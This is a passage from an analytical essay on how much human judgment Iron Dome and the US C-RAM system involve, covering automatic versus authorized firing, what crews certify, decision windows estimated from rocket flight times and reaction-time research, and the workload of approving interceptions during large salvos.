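Surprisingly, the soldiers don't mention friendly aircraft, though a mistake there could kill a pilot. The reporters may not have asked, or the army may prefer not to discuss it. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that armies generally feed the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into their air defenses during operations. Human operators would then matter most when that data is late or wrong, for instance if a pilot has changed course and a controller has phoned the battery about it.

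Elisha argues against leaving the decision to a machine with the example of a child playing on sandy ground outside a city, whom the radar would not detect. But an operator in a closed cabin can't see the child either. The example supports his argument only if someone has told the crew that people are there, or if the operator knows the place well enough to guess, say because families go there on Saturdays. Even then, it might be better to redraw the defended area before the next attack.

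His point about ammunition is stronger. Reloading takes minutes, according to Israel Today, and whether to save interceptors depends on how many more rockets are coming. The rules set before an attack already rely on a guess at that number, but an officer with a fresh intelligence briefing may be able to make a better one.

### Whether a battery can fire on its own

Iron Dome crews firmly deny that the system fires on its own. Kisilov said there is "no such thing as auto-pilot", and Israel Today reported that soldiers make the final decision every time. These were soldiers talking to Israeli reporters, and they had little reason to play down their own role. Still, their accounts fit with the Pentagon's. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021), the companion to their study of 28 air defense systems, cites a 2020 report on the US defense secretary's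 visit to Israel that described Iron Dome as always having a "man in the loop".

The same catalogue also contains the best evidence for an automatic mode. It reports that Iron Dome can operate in both automatic and manual modes, but cites only an American television network's news item for this. More usefully, it quotes an Israeli defense official who, early in the system's development, described it as "designed for man-in-the-loop as well as autonomous operations". The official added that the emphasis at that stage was on algorithms rather than autonomy, and that the balance between people and automation should depend on the situation.

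SIPRI similarly describes authorization and veto as two modes that air defenses can have. It says the choice between them for Iron Dome and Patriot depends on the nature and imminence of the threat and on the circumstances. SIPRI cites no document for this claim, and it warns that information about how armies use these systems is too scarce for detailed comparison. None of these accounts gives a more precise condition for switching to automatic or identifies an engagement in which a crew did so.

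Legal scholars have tended to go further. Block writes that Iron Dome's designers gave it an "automated setting" to cope with large numbers of rockets arriving without warning. Like Richemond-Barak and Feinberg, Block cites Michael Schmitt to say that people supervise the system, so the two articles are not independent reports of what happens in the cabin. The lawyers mainly ask what category of weapon Iron Dome belongs to, and the answer can depend on what the system can do, regardless of what its crews allow.

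Patel's interviewer at CSIS asked him whether Iron Dome is automated enough to launch on its own when it detects something coming. Patel answered that its designers had originally thought an operator would have no time to intervene, but that the system does let one do so. He added that officers receive the automated recommendation and must quickly decide whether to shoot. That sounds like authorization, though "intervene" alone could describe a veto over a launch that would otherwise go ahead.

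The same ambiguity appears in *קרב ההגנה האקטיבית אתגרי המפקד* ("The Active Defense Battle: The Commander's Challenges"), an article that Zion Shai, a former Israeli air defense commander, wrote for the army's journal. Shai calls the human factor decisive in missile defense and wants soldiers who understand the system and can intervene in its decisions. That wording leaves the first decision with the system, but he was writing about missile defense generally, while Iron Dome was still in development.

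Watts and Bode quote a press report saying that C-Dome, the naval version, allows both automatic and semi-automatic engagements. This is weak evidence about the land batteries because, according to Patel, the interceptors on Israel's newest corvettes use the ship's own radar and command system. The US Marines plan to fire the same interceptors through their own radar and command system. Whether a person must approve a launch depends on the command software and the orders of the force using it, so it can differ between two forces with identical missiles.

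Iron Dome probably has an automatic mode, because an official described one at the design stage and nobody responsible for the system has clearly denied it. Kisilov's remark about autopilot may describe how his crew worked rather than everything the software allows. But evidence from actual engagements on land suggests that crews authorize launches. Even after the 2018 launches at machine-gun fire, when blaming an automatic setting would have been convenient, the head of Israel's air defenses said, "we had five seconds to decide".

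### Stopping an interceptor in flight

A human may still be able to stop an attack after approving a launch. According to SIPRI, an operator who supervises an air defense system in automatic mode can always abort the attack, and a commander can stop the weapon at any time. SIPRI is describing air defenses in general, and it doesn't distinguish between canceling a launch and destroying an interceptor already in the air. Iron Dome's design would suit an in-flight abort, since the ground radar guides the interceptor during the first part of its flight, and a link that carries course corrections could also carry an order to turn away or self-destruct.

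Even in a battery that needs authorization to fire, the power to abort is a veto, and the crew has little time to use it. Israel Today gives the interceptor's top speed as 2.5 times the speed of sound, or about 850 meters per second. At that speed it would cover 5 kilometers in about six seconds, and the crew would have to notice a problem, agree on it and abort within that time.

Few discoveries after launch would justify an abort. If better tracking shows that the rocket will land in a field, aborting would still drop debris somewhere and would save no money, since the interceptor is already spent. An abort makes much more sense if a friendly aircraft has strayed into the interceptor's path or the target turns out to be an aircraft. But if the crew aborts by mistake, the rocket keeps coming, and there may not be time to launch another interceptor.

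## What a US C-RAM crew authorizes

A C-RAM crew decides only whether a gun should fire, whereas an Iron Dome officer can pick from a list of interception plans. In the Army's brief public description, the system identifies incoming munitions "with a human operator certifying the target" (Kenney, 2012, *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*). Certifying could mean confirming that the object is a rocket or mortar bomb, checking that no friendly aircraft is in the way, or releasing the gun to fire when its own computer is ready. The Army restricts its dedicated C-RAM manual to the US government and its contractors, but a public manual, program office briefings and interviews with soldiers largely explain what the operator does.

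### The network

C-RAM is a network of equipment spread across a base, and the gun is one part of it. According to the U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), a public field manual, each unit has a Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar, which covers every direction out to about 7.5 kilometers. Armies use counter-fire radars like this one to trace a shell or mortar bomb back to the weapon that fired it. Larger counter-fire radars share their tracks while locating targets for friendly artillery, and a separate radar called Sentinel tracks aircraft. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) Delivers on Promises and Saves Lives* (Bloodsworth, 2009), a briefing by the program office's head of testing, also includes acoustic sensors in the network.

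All these tracks go to FAAD C2, C-RAM's battle management software. It matches tracks that belong to the same projectile, then alerts the gun and the warning system. The network also sends the launch point to friendly artillery and aircraft, in case they can attack the mortar crew.

The gun can find targets without the rest of the network, using a search radar, a tracking radar and an infrared camera. The US Navy depends on this ability at sea, where the weapon responds automatically, faster than a human can react, according to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025).

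C-RAM's crews work in two places, which Bloodsworth's *C-RAM* (2010) shows as an engagement operations cell and a base defense operations cell. Hiatt's *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex* (2010) describes this arrangement at a large group of American bases in Baghdad, where the unit had 60 soldiers and 55 sailors. Soldiers in the engagement cell controlled the guns remotely, while soldiers in the base defense center ran the alarms. An armed sailor stood by each gun day and night to deal with faults, but the order to fire came from the engagement cell.

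### One mortar bomb, from launch to burst

The table lists the steps when the mortar bomb from the earlier example, which travels 5 kilometers in about 32 seconds, is fired at a base that has a gun. The middle steps can overlap because the gun may already be tracking the bomb when the crew approves the shot.

| What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|
| A counter-fire radar detects the bomb and estimates its launch point and impact point | Nobody |
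| The command software combines the tracks from different sensors and displays the result with nearby aircraft | Nobody |
| The alarm sounds in the part of the base at risk | Nobody, or an operator who triggers it |
| The crew checks the track and the airspace, and an officer orders the gun to fire | The officer and the crew |
| The gun's radar tracks the bomb, and the gun fires once it has a good shot | Apparently nobody |
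| Rounds that miss the bomb explode in the air | Nobody |

Without drag, this bomb would come within 2 kilometers of the gun only about 10 seconds before it lands, so the crew can do some of its checking while the bomb is still out of range.

In a training exercise reported in Army Technology's *C-RAM system*, the gun intercepted its target with a four-second burst. At the gun's full rate of fire, a burst of that length would use about 300 rounds.

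### What the operator certifies

Captain Kristopher Perrin, a battery commander in Baghdad, told Hiatt that soldiers process the track and the "battle captain" gives the command to fire if the airspace is clear and the projectile meets known criteria for a rocket or mortar bomb. Battle captain is a job rather than a rank, and First Lieutenant Ernie Young was one of the battle captains there. Young said the crew needed only seconds to decide what to do.

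The job looked similar at Joint Base Balad, another large base in Iraq. Sergeant Brandon Breed worked in the engagement cell there, and *Counter-attack System Brings Soldiers, Sailors Together* (Twist, 2010) reports that his team had the main responsibility for confirming possible threats. Breed described the role as "the person that acknowledges the incoming attack".

Confirming that a track is hostile fire probably takes little judgment. Few other objects fly along a ballistic arc at that speed, and the software has already compared the track with the expected profile of a mortar bomb. A bomb that friendly troops fire from inside the base would look much the same on radar, but its predicted impact point would be outside, so there would be no reason to engage it.

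The crew's approval then has to reach the gun. A diagram in Bloodsworth shows the messages that pass between C-RAM's parts. One of them, apparently between the command software and the gun, is named "Fire Permit", which suggests that the crew gives permission and the gun's computer sets the moment of firing. We Are The Mighty, a military news and entertainment site, similarly describes the gun firing "at the optimal moment". The site is a weak source, but the arrangement makes sense because the falling bomb travels about 20 meters in a tenth of a second, too fast for a person pressing a trigger to time the shot well.

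Certifying a target therefore most likely combines all three possibilities. The crew confirms that the track is hostile and the airspace is clear, and the battle captain orders the gun released to fire when it is ready. The gun holds fire until that order comes, so the order is an authorization rather than a veto, which is evidence against Peter W. Singer's view that the operator has only a veto.

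It is less clear whether a fire permit applies to a single bomb or stays in force for a whole attack. Perrin's wording suggests that the crew checks each projectile. But if the battle captain releases the gun once and leaves it released, the crew has authorized only the first shot and can only veto later ones.

The public manual doesn't make clear whether a C-RAM crew needs outside approval to intercept an incoming round. According to one passage, a C-RAM platoon leader can ask the base commander for "engagement authorization", but the passage is about finding the enemy's launch point quickly, so the authorization may be for firing back at the mortar crew. The manual's general rule is that short-range air defense crews make engagement decisions locally, within their rules of engagement. This is consistent with Perrin's account, in which the engagement cell decides without asking anyone else.

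The Army checked the results afterward. According to Bloodsworth, a team of analysts examined the data from every attack, including the successful defenses, and normally finished within 24 hours for major attacks. Their findings could lead to changes in the crews' procedures. The reviews also gave the Army a way to find out whether crews were approving the right shots.

### Why clear airspace matters most

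The danger to a helicopter is that it crosses the line of fire while the gun is shooting at something else. This can easily happen at a busy base, because the gun fires upward into airspace that the base's own aircraft use. A crew is unlikely to mistake a helicopter for a mortar bomb.

A rough calculation shows why the crew should be cautious. Suppose a mortar bomb that lands on the base has a 5% chance of killing someone, and the gun destroys 65% of the bombs it fires at, the middle of the range that Klevemann (2008), in *C-RAM system protects deployed service members*, reports from tests. Firing then saves 0.65 × 0.05, or 0.0325, lives on average. If a helicopter with ten people aboard is near the line of fire, the burst will on average kill more people than it saves once the chance of killing everyone aboard exceeds 0.0325 / 10, or about 1 in 300. The real numbers vary, but holding fire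 is often the better choice when an aircraft is close. The Pentagon's testing office seems to have taken a similar view in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, which describes interception as an option for the base commander rather than something the system must always attempt.

Software also checks for friendly aircraft. *Countering capability intercepts 100th rocket, mortar in Iraq* (Rider, 2008) quotes the program's director, Michael Van Rassen, as saying that C-RAM had "automatically aborted" some possible engagements because its rounds could have endangered friendly aircraft. He did not say how many. Each abort may have let a rocket or mortar bomb through, a risk the Army evidently accepted.

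If the software already holds fire for aircraft in its data, the crew's check matters mainly for aircraft missing from that data, such as a small drone that radar doesn't detect or a helicopter that takes off early. Someone in the operations center may have heard about such an aircraft over the radio. The 2022 manual offers limited support for this. Based on field experience, it recommends placing a leader from the C-RAM unit beside the staff who direct surveillance and artillery, to make it easier to confirm a target with drones and quickly get clearance to fire. The passage is probably about return fire, but the same staff may also know about friendly aircraft that the crew's display doesn't show.

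The gun's self-destructing rounds limit the harm on the ground. Each round contains a tracer, a burning compound that sets off the explosive when it burns out. Kenney writes that the rounds explode at a certain altitude, but that altitude depends on how steeply the gun was pointing. Small fragments fall instead of whole 20-millimeter rounds, so injuries on the ground are less likely but still possible. A round can still hit a helicopter before the tracer burns out, so the crew has to check the airspace.

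### The alarm

Sources disagree about whether a person has to sound the alarm. Klevemann writes that the software that predicts a projectile's path also activates the warning system, without an operator. *C-RAM Soldiers scan Basra skies for hostile rockets* (Lawrence, 2009) describes an operator sounding it at Basra in southern Iraq. Private Dustin Clark was on a night shift when the console began to beep. He picked up the incoming rockets, tracked them, and then sounded the general alarm. Kenney writes that the operator certifies the target before the alarm goes off, so one human check would serve for both the warning and the shot.

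The software could probably trigger the alarm without a person, but some units chose to have an operator do it. The 2022 manual is consistent with this. It describes a system that detects attacks and sends out warnings, but it also discusses which room on the base is best for triggering a warning.

Waiting for an operator's approval leaves people less time to take cover. Captain Mike Harrison, who commanded a warning battery in Baghdad, told Klevemann that the alarm gave people about 10 seconds to get into a bunker. An operator who takes three seconds to confirm the track uses up nearly a third of that time.

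A false alarm does much less harm than firing the gun by mistake, especially since C-RAM warns only the part of the base in danger unless the commander wants the alarm to sound everywhere. The Baghdad bases had more than 200 warning towers for this purpose. A unit can adjust its settings if false alarms become too common, but it can't undo a burst that has hit a helicopter. Automating the alarm is therefore reasonable even if a person must approve firing the gun.

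### Combat record

The Phalanx made its first combat interception in March 2006, on land in Iraq rather than at sea. By late March 2008 it had shot down 100 rockets and mortar bombs, according to Rider, and C-RAM had given more than 1,500 warnings. By early 2016 the totals had passed 300 interceptions and 5,500 warnings.

Those figures amount to one interception for every 15 to 18 warnings, but this doesn't mean that the gun usually missed, because most bases had no gun. According to Bloodsworth, 15 bases had C-RAM's warning equipment in early 2009, and only three of them had the gun. The gun also can't reach every projectile that lands on a large base. Calculating a combat success rate would require the number of times crews fired, which these sources don't give. The 60 to 70% that Klevemann reports comes from tests, where the crew knows a target is coming.

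In Afghanistan, one battery destroyed or deflected more than 40 rockets and mortar bombs during a deployment in the mid-2010s. The best-known engagement there was on August 30, 2021, in the last hours of the American withdrawal, when attackers launched five rockets at Kabul's airport. An Army general told reporters at the Pentagon that C-RAM intercepted one of them (Military Times, 2021). Defense Daily reported that three others landed outside the airfield and one landed inside without endangering anyone.

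The gun intercepted one of the five rockets, but only two threatened the airfield, and it isn't supposed to engage projectiles that will land outside the area it protects. It may have missed the other threatening rocket, that rocket may have been out of range, or the crew or the software may have held fire because of an aircraft. In its brief statement, the Pentagon did not specify which of these happened.

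The people who approve these shots aren't always air defense specialists. *Iowa Soldiers make history in U.S. Army air defense mission* (Smith, 2022) describes Iowa National Guard soldiers who manned the guns around the clock at Al Asad, an air base in western Iraq, in June 2021. Most were artillerymen and maintenance workers, and air defense was completely new to them. Army Technology describes a six-week certification course for soldiers about to deploy with C-RAM. Six weeks may be enough to learn a fixed set of checks, but it leaves less time to learn when to doubt the display.

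Iran-aligned militias stepped up attacks on American bases in Iraq and Syria after October 2023. Nguyen (2024), in *Dragonslayer Battalion Tests New Way to Deploy LPWS*, credits C-RAM with successfully defending troops in the two countries from more than 100 recent attacks. The figure counts attacks rather than interceptions, so it may include cases where C-RAM only warned people to take cover. Nguyen is also an officer writing about the Army's own equipment, and "successfully" could cover a wide range of outcomes.

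### The planned successor

The Army's planned successor to C-RAM is the Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC), a name that has covered different things over the years. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM)* (2011), a handbook entry, describes the first stage of IFPC as just C-RAM's warning equipment, which the Army planned to give to all its brigade combat teams. A later stage adds a missile launcher, and in August 2021 the Army chose Enduring Shield over Iron Dome for this role. Enduring Shield fires a version of the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile that fighter aircraft also carry, and works with the Sentinel radar through a newer command network. The Army's 2022 manual listed the new system as not yet in service.

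The new system is meant to stop cruise missiles and drones as well as rockets and mortar bombs. The added targets are likely to change the crew's job more than the switch from a gun to a missile. A drone can fly much like a small airplane, so the crew can't rely on a ballistic arc to show that the object is hostile. The manual requires short-range air defense crews to identify any aircraft by sight before they engage it, which takes time and a clear view.

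The missile also reaches much farther than the gun, which gives the crew more time for each decision but a larger area to check for friendly aircraft. Each shot uses an expensive missile rather than a few hundred rounds, so crews or their commanders will have to consider whether a target is worth it. These differences would bring the role closer to that of an Iron Dome officer. Whether a person must approve every launch will depend on the command software and the Army's rules, as it does with Iron Dome.

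### C-RAM and Iron Dome compared

The two systems also differ in what a crew can do after firing. A C-RAM operator might be able to cut a burst short, but the gun would fire about 75 more rounds in the second the operator took to react, and nobody can stop a round in flight. An Iron Dome interceptor has a radio link to the ground, so the crew may be able to abort it.

| | Iron Dome | C-RAM |
|---|---|---|
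| What it defends | Towns and strategic sites, within up to 150 square kilometers per battery | Part or all of one base, within about 12.5 square kilometers per gun |
| What the crew confirms | The object is a rocket, it threatens a defended area, and the proposed interception is acceptable | The track is hostile fire and the airspace is clear |
| Who confirms it | The officer in charge of the shift | The battle captain, with the crew of the engagement operations cell |
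| What the crew can stop after firing | Possibly an interceptor in flight | At most the rest of a burst |

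## How many seconds are left for a decision

A crew can spend only part of a rocket's flight deciding whether to shoot. The radar needs the first seconds to form a track, and the interceptor needs time to reach the rocket while it is still well above the ground. The decision window is the time that remains:

decision window = flight time − tracking time − flight time of the interceptor or shell − safety margin

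Neither Israel nor the US Army publishes these figures, but basic physics gives a fair estimate of the flight time, and officials and critics have provided numbers for some of the others.

### Flight time

Without air resistance, a projectile that leaves the ground at speed v and angle θ rises until gravity cancels its upward speed, v sin θ, and then takes equally long to fall. Its flight time T is therefore 2v sin θ / g. Combining this with the range formula, R = v² sin(2θ) / g, removes the speed:

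T = √(2R tan θ / g)

At a launch angle of 45 degrees, tan θ is 1, so a rocket that travels 5 kilometers is in the air for √(10,000 / 9.81), or about 32 seconds. A rocket launched at 30 degrees covers the same distance in 24 seconds. Flight time grows with the square root of distance, so a rocket that goes four times as far at the same angle takes twice as long.

Real flights can last longer than the formula predicts. In The Times of Israel's *IDF officer lays out Code Red siren dilemmas*, Lieutenant Colonel Levi Itach, head of the Israeli army's early warning branch, says a Grad rocket with a range of 40 kilometers flies for two minutes. The formula gives 90 seconds at 45 degrees. Drag slows a real rocket, and a rocket launched at about 60 degrees would take two minutes to cover that distance even without drag.

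Flight times can also be much shorter. *Protecting Sderot and the murky waters of politics* (2008), a post on the blog Simply Jews, quotes a 2008 article by the Israeli defense analyst Reuven Pedatzur, who put the flight from the edge of Gaza to Sderot, 1.8 kilometers away, at about nine seconds. He seems to have simply divided the distance by a speed of 200 meters per second, but the answer holds for a low trajectory. The formula gives nine seconds for a launch at 12 degrees and 19 seconds at 45 degrees.

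### What to subtract

The most specific timeline for Iron Dome comes from Yossi Horowitz, an official at Rafael, the company that makes it. He told The Washington Times (2008) that the radar had to detect a rocket five seconds after launch, that tracking had to be complete after ten, and that the interceptor had to destroy the rocket by 38 seconds. Pedatzur, citing Rafael's data, gave the interceptor's average flight as 15 seconds. Together, these figures leave about 13 seconds to decide and launch. They were planning figures for a system that had not yet entered service.

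Iron Dome has become faster since then. According to Defense Update, new radar modes and quicker processing made possible the system's first interceptions of mortar bombs, which are in the air for only 10 to 30 seconds. Israel National News' *Major upgrade boosts Iron Dome's ability to counter UAV swarms* (2026) reports a further upgrade against barrages fired at very rapid rates. The table below therefore includes a second, faster set of figures for Iron Dome. These figures are guesses, and they include eight seconds for the interceptor to accelerate and reach a target about 5 kilometers away.

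C-RAM's rounds have less distance to cover. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the naval Phalanx's muzzle velocity as 1.1 kilometers per second, so a round would take 1.8 seconds to travel 2 kilometers without drag, and a little longer with it. The gun also needs time to fire, but little extra time to aim because, according to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2007), the radars point it at the projectile before the projectile comes within range.

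| Seconds to subtract | Iron Dome, 2008 figures | Iron Dome, faster | C-RAM gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a track | 10 (reported) | 6 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) |
| Flight of the interceptor or shell | 15 (reported) | 8 (assumed) | 2 (calculated) |
| Length of the burst | – | – | 4 (from one exercise) |
| Safety margin | 3 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) |
| Total | 28 | 17 | 14 |

Three seconds before landing, the projectiles in these examples are about 300 to 1,300 meters up. For the gun, the margin also reflects the weapon's limits at close range, since the National Academies rate the naval version as ineffective within half a kilometer.

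### The decision window

Subtracting those totals from the flight times gives the following windows, in seconds. All of them ignore drag.

| Projectile | Flight time | Iron Dome, 2008 figures | Iron Dome, faster | C-RAM gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar bomb, 3 km at 45° | 25 | none | 8 | 11 |
| Rocket, 5 km at 30° | 24 | none | 7 | 10 |
| Rocket, 5 km at 45° | 32 | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| Rocket, 20 km at 45° | 64 | 36 | 47 | 8, with a shorter burst |
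| Rocket, 40 km at 45° | 90 | 62 | 73 | none |

Rockets launched from nearby leave Iron Dome the least time for a decision, because their flight is shorter but the time deducted from it stays roughly the same. In the 2008 figures, the 40-kilometer rocket is in the air almost three times as long as the 5-kilometer one, but its decision window is about 16 times as long.

The gun's windows don't follow this pattern. The last two rows of the table assume that C-RAM relies on its small counter-mortar radar, which has a range of about 7.5 kilometers. That radar would first detect the 20-kilometer rocket about 20 seconds before impact, and the faster 40-kilometer rocket about 13 seconds before. Without drag, the 40-kilometer rocket would then cross the gun's effective range in just over three seconds, leaving almost no time to fire before the safety margin. A larger radar that shares its tracks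 would give the crew more warning, but no more time with the rocket in the gun's range. Drag would slow the rocket and slightly lengthen both the warning and the time in range.

The windows are also upper limits, since a crew that uses all of its time probably can't fire again if the first shot misses. Israel's warning officers face a similar tradeoff with the sirens, because waiting longer would spare more people an unnecessary run to a shelter but leave the others less time. Itach's soldiers receive notice of a launch after five seconds, and five seconds later more radars narrow down the target area. People get 45 seconds of warning for the 40-kilometer Grad, which flies for two minutes. Near Gaza the warning can be as short as 15 seconds, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*.

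Removing human approval would allow more interceptions only within a narrow band of launch distances. If a crew needs four seconds to approve a shot, then on the 2008 figures an automatic battery could engage rockets fired at 45 degrees from as close as about 3.8 kilometers, compared with 5.0 for a battery that waits for approval. With the faster figures, the distances are 1.4 and 2.2 kilometers. Pedatzur's nine-second flight to Sderot would be over before an interceptor could arrive, even if nobody had to approve the shot.

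The older figures roughly match published estimates of Iron Dome's minimum range. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* says it can intercept projectiles fired from about 4 to 70 kilometers away. Shapir (2013) notes in *Lessons from the Iron Dome* that Israel hasn't published the minimum, and reports critics' claims that the system can't stop anything fired from less than 5 to 7 kilometers away and struggles with flat shots from as far as 16 to 18 kilometers. The second claim is plausible on the 2008 figures, since a rocket launched at about 620 meters per second and an angle of 13 degrees travels 17 kilometers in 28 seconds, which leaves no window. The later interceptions of mortar bombs suggest that the minimum has since come down. By mid-2018 the IDF said Iron Dome could hit medium-sized mortar shells, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF said to boost Iron Dome deployment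 in Gaza vicinity*.

### The times crews report

Soldiers' accounts fall within the same range as these estimates. Lieutenant O told The Jerusalem Post that he had three to five seconds to weigh the issues and fire, though other incidents left more time. He said operators can tell immediately from the rocket's trajectory which kind of incident they are facing. Lieutenant Kisilov said operators have at most 15 seconds to decide on a rocket like those fired at Eilat, and usually less. His own decision there took 14 seconds.

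In 2018, a battery fired at what turned out to be machine-gun bullets. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defenses, said in Ynetnews' *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* that the crew had five seconds because the range was 5 kilometers. That is well within the table's windows for a 5-kilometer rocket, which run from none to 15 seconds depending on the angle and the assumptions, but these windows vary too much for the case to confirm any one set of assumptions.

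Mosaic's *How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018) gives a very different account, in which short-range rockets and mortar bombs from Gaza would leave less than 15 seconds to decide, so an automated system would make the choice while five soldiers watched, with no time to press a button. The passage describes what the developers planned, and the crews' later accounts contradict it. The reasoning is also weak, because a person can press a button in far less than 15 seconds. Having too little time to judge whether the computer is right would be a better reason to automate the choice.

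Soldiers who worked with C-RAM don't give exact figures. Lawrence writes only that the operator who sounded the alarm at Basra picked up the rockets "within seconds". The shortest estimate, Peter W. Singer's half-second for a veto, is hard to reconcile with the table's 10 to 18 seconds for short-range fire. It might be the time an operator has left to stop the gun once it is about to fire, or it might refer to the naval Phalanx working on its own.

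Crews can have more time to decide about other threats. Suppose a radar detects a drone 20 kilometers away, flying at 50 meters per second. The drone needs 400 seconds to arrive, so after subtracting half a minute for tracking and interception, the crew has about six minutes. It can watch the drone, call a superior and wait for an answer, as Lieutenant O did. The crew has less time if it notices the drone late. Lieutenant Shavit, who shot one down with a Patriot missile in 2014, told Ynetnews that such an incident can last 10 to 45 seconds. According to TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched*, General Dan Caine said the Patriot crew defending Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, against Iranian ballistic missiles had about two minutes to succeed or fail. Those two minutes seem to cover the whole engagement, so the crew had less time than that to decide.

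### What a person can do in five seconds

The fastest response is a simple reaction, in which a person expects one signal and has one thing to do. In laboratory tests, people press a button about 0.2 to 0.25 seconds after a light comes on. Singer's half-second would leave time for a simple reaction, but not for reading anything on a screen.

People take longer to react when they have to choose between responses. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so each doubling adds about the same delay. A reaction typically takes 0.2 seconds plus 0.15 seconds for each doubling, so choosing between two responses takes about 0.35 seconds and choosing among eight takes about 0.65. These values apply when the person has practiced and each signal clearly calls for one response. They don't include the time needed to work out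 what the signal means.

Checking a display takes even longer. The eye usually rests on a spot for 0.2 to 0.3 seconds before moving on, and a person may need several of these pauses to read a label or compare two symbols. In 1980 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell estimated from tests of computer users that people need about 1.35 seconds of mental preparation before a step in a routine task. These measurements, with some assumptions about the cabin, give a rough estimate of how long it takes to approve an Iron Dome launch.

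| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the new red mark | 0.3 (from laboratory tests) |
| Look at the predicted impact point, the airspace and the proposed launcher | 1.5 (assumed, half a second each) |
| Settle on an answer | 1.35 (measured for routine computer tasks) |
| Give the order, and have a soldier press the switch | 1.0 (assumed) |
| Total | about 4 |

In three to five seconds, a trained officer can look over a proposed interception plan once and approve or refuse it. The officer doesn't have time to read through other plans, or to ask a question and think about the answer.

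Real crews may also be slower than volunteers in a laboratory, who know that a signal is coming. The operator at Basra had watched the sky for six months without an attack before his console began to beep. An alarm helps, but someone doing maintenance or talking to a colleague may still need a second or two to turn to the screen and understand it.

Training helps most when the attack looks familiar. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighting commanders in the 1980s, found that they seldom compared options. They recognized the type of fire and did the first thing that seemed likely to work. Kisilov seems to have recognized the rockets at Eilat in the same way. An operator relying on quick recognition can catch an obvious mistake, such as a track that starts in the middle of the sea, but is less likely to catch a false track that looks like an ordinary rocket.

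Investigating a doubtful track takes more time because the officer needs information that isn't on the screen. Kisilov had just enough time to ask his technician one question. Calling an air traffic controller, describing the track and waiting for a reply might take 20 seconds or more. In the table, an Iron Dome crew has time for that call with the 20- and 40-kilometer rockets, but not with anything fired from 5 kilometers or less. Bode and Watts argue that the speed of air defense systems is one reason their operators can't exercise deliberative control. Their argument fits the near launches much better than the distant ones, where the crew may have most of a minute.

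When only five seconds are left, the crew has to settle any doubt with a rule it already knows. One rule for quiet periods, according to Haimovich, was to fire if there was even a slight chance of harm to civilians or property.

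## How salvos are handled, and the rules set before they arrive

An Iron Dome officer can approve a shot in four seconds when rockets come one at a time. In a salvo, the officer must make several of these decisions at once, and each approval uses up an interceptor that may be needed for the next rocket. A crew can't work out its priorities while the rockets are falling, so commanders set an interception policy beforehand, with rules on what to engage, what to let fall and how many interceptors to use.

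### The workload in a large salvo

On May 11, 2021, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, launched one of the densest salvos Iron Dome had faced. Hamas said it had fired 137 rockets at the cities of Ashkelon and Ashdod in five minutes (BBC News, 2021). Michael Armstrong gave the same figures in The Conversation that month and attributed his rocket counts to Israel's military and security agency. Hamas also fired a separate volley at the Tel Aviv area. Gross and Boxerman reported in The Times of Israel that Hamas claimed to have fired more than 130 rockets in that volley, but they did not say how long it lasted.

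An officer who spent four seconds on each of the 137 rockets would need 548 seconds but have only 300. But the computer doesn't propose shots at rockets that will land in open areas. During the fighting, Armstrong estimated that about half of the rockets threatened populated areas, and CSIS's *Israel, Hamas Exchange Missile Fires* also gives half. Armstrong later put the share at 36% for that conflict and 40% for August 2022.

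The table shows the workload for several arrangements. The last row assumes the officer approves rockets in groups of five and spends six seconds on each group.

| Arrangement | Decisions per officer | Work in 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The officer decides on every rocket | 137 | 548 s |
| The computer passes on 50% | 69 | 274 s |
| The computer passes on 40% | 55 | 219 s |
| The computer passes on 40%, and two batteries share them | 27 | 110 s |
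| The computer passes on 40%, and one officer approves them in groups | 11 | 66 s |

With the computer's filtering, one officer can keep up with the average rate over five minutes but can still fall behind during a burst. For rockets fired from 20 kilometers away, the decision window is about 36 to 47 seconds. If they all launch at once, one officer has time for nine to eleven separate approvals, enough for a burst of 22 to 27 rockets if 40% of them need approval. For rockets fired from 5 kilometers away, the window is 4 to 15 seconds, enough for one to three approvals, or a burst of two to seven rockets.

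A well-equipped army with vehicle-mounted launchers could therefore outpace an officer who approves every shot separately. The groups in Gaza fired their 137 rockets at an average of one every 2.2 seconds, and Armstrong noted that regular artillery units fire much faster.

How much a second operator speeds up the response to a salvo depends on who must approve each shot. An average shift has five soldiers, according to Ynet's *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’*: a commander, a technician and the soldiers who operate the interceptions. If two of those soldiers can each approve shots under a standing order, the crew can handle twice as many rockets. If the officer in charge has to approve every shot aloud, as Lieutenant O's account suggests, a second operator saves only the time it takes to press the switch.

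### Single or grouped approvals

Public accounts don't make clear whether crews approve interceptions one at a time or in groups. Defense Update describes a separate set of interception plans for each target, and O spoke of approving one interceptor against one target, but Lieutenant Kisilov described a single decision at Eilat that covered four rockets. Both could be true if an officer gives one order for a cluster of rockets heading for the same town and a soldier then launches the interceptors one by one. Elisha, the operator who spoke to Israel Today, said only that when many rockets come at once, the crew must decide "in a flash" which ones to shoot down.

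Group approval saves time because the officer checks the airspace and the overall situation once instead of five times. But the officer can easily miss one false track among four real rockets, especially if all five seem to come from the same place.

### What runs out first

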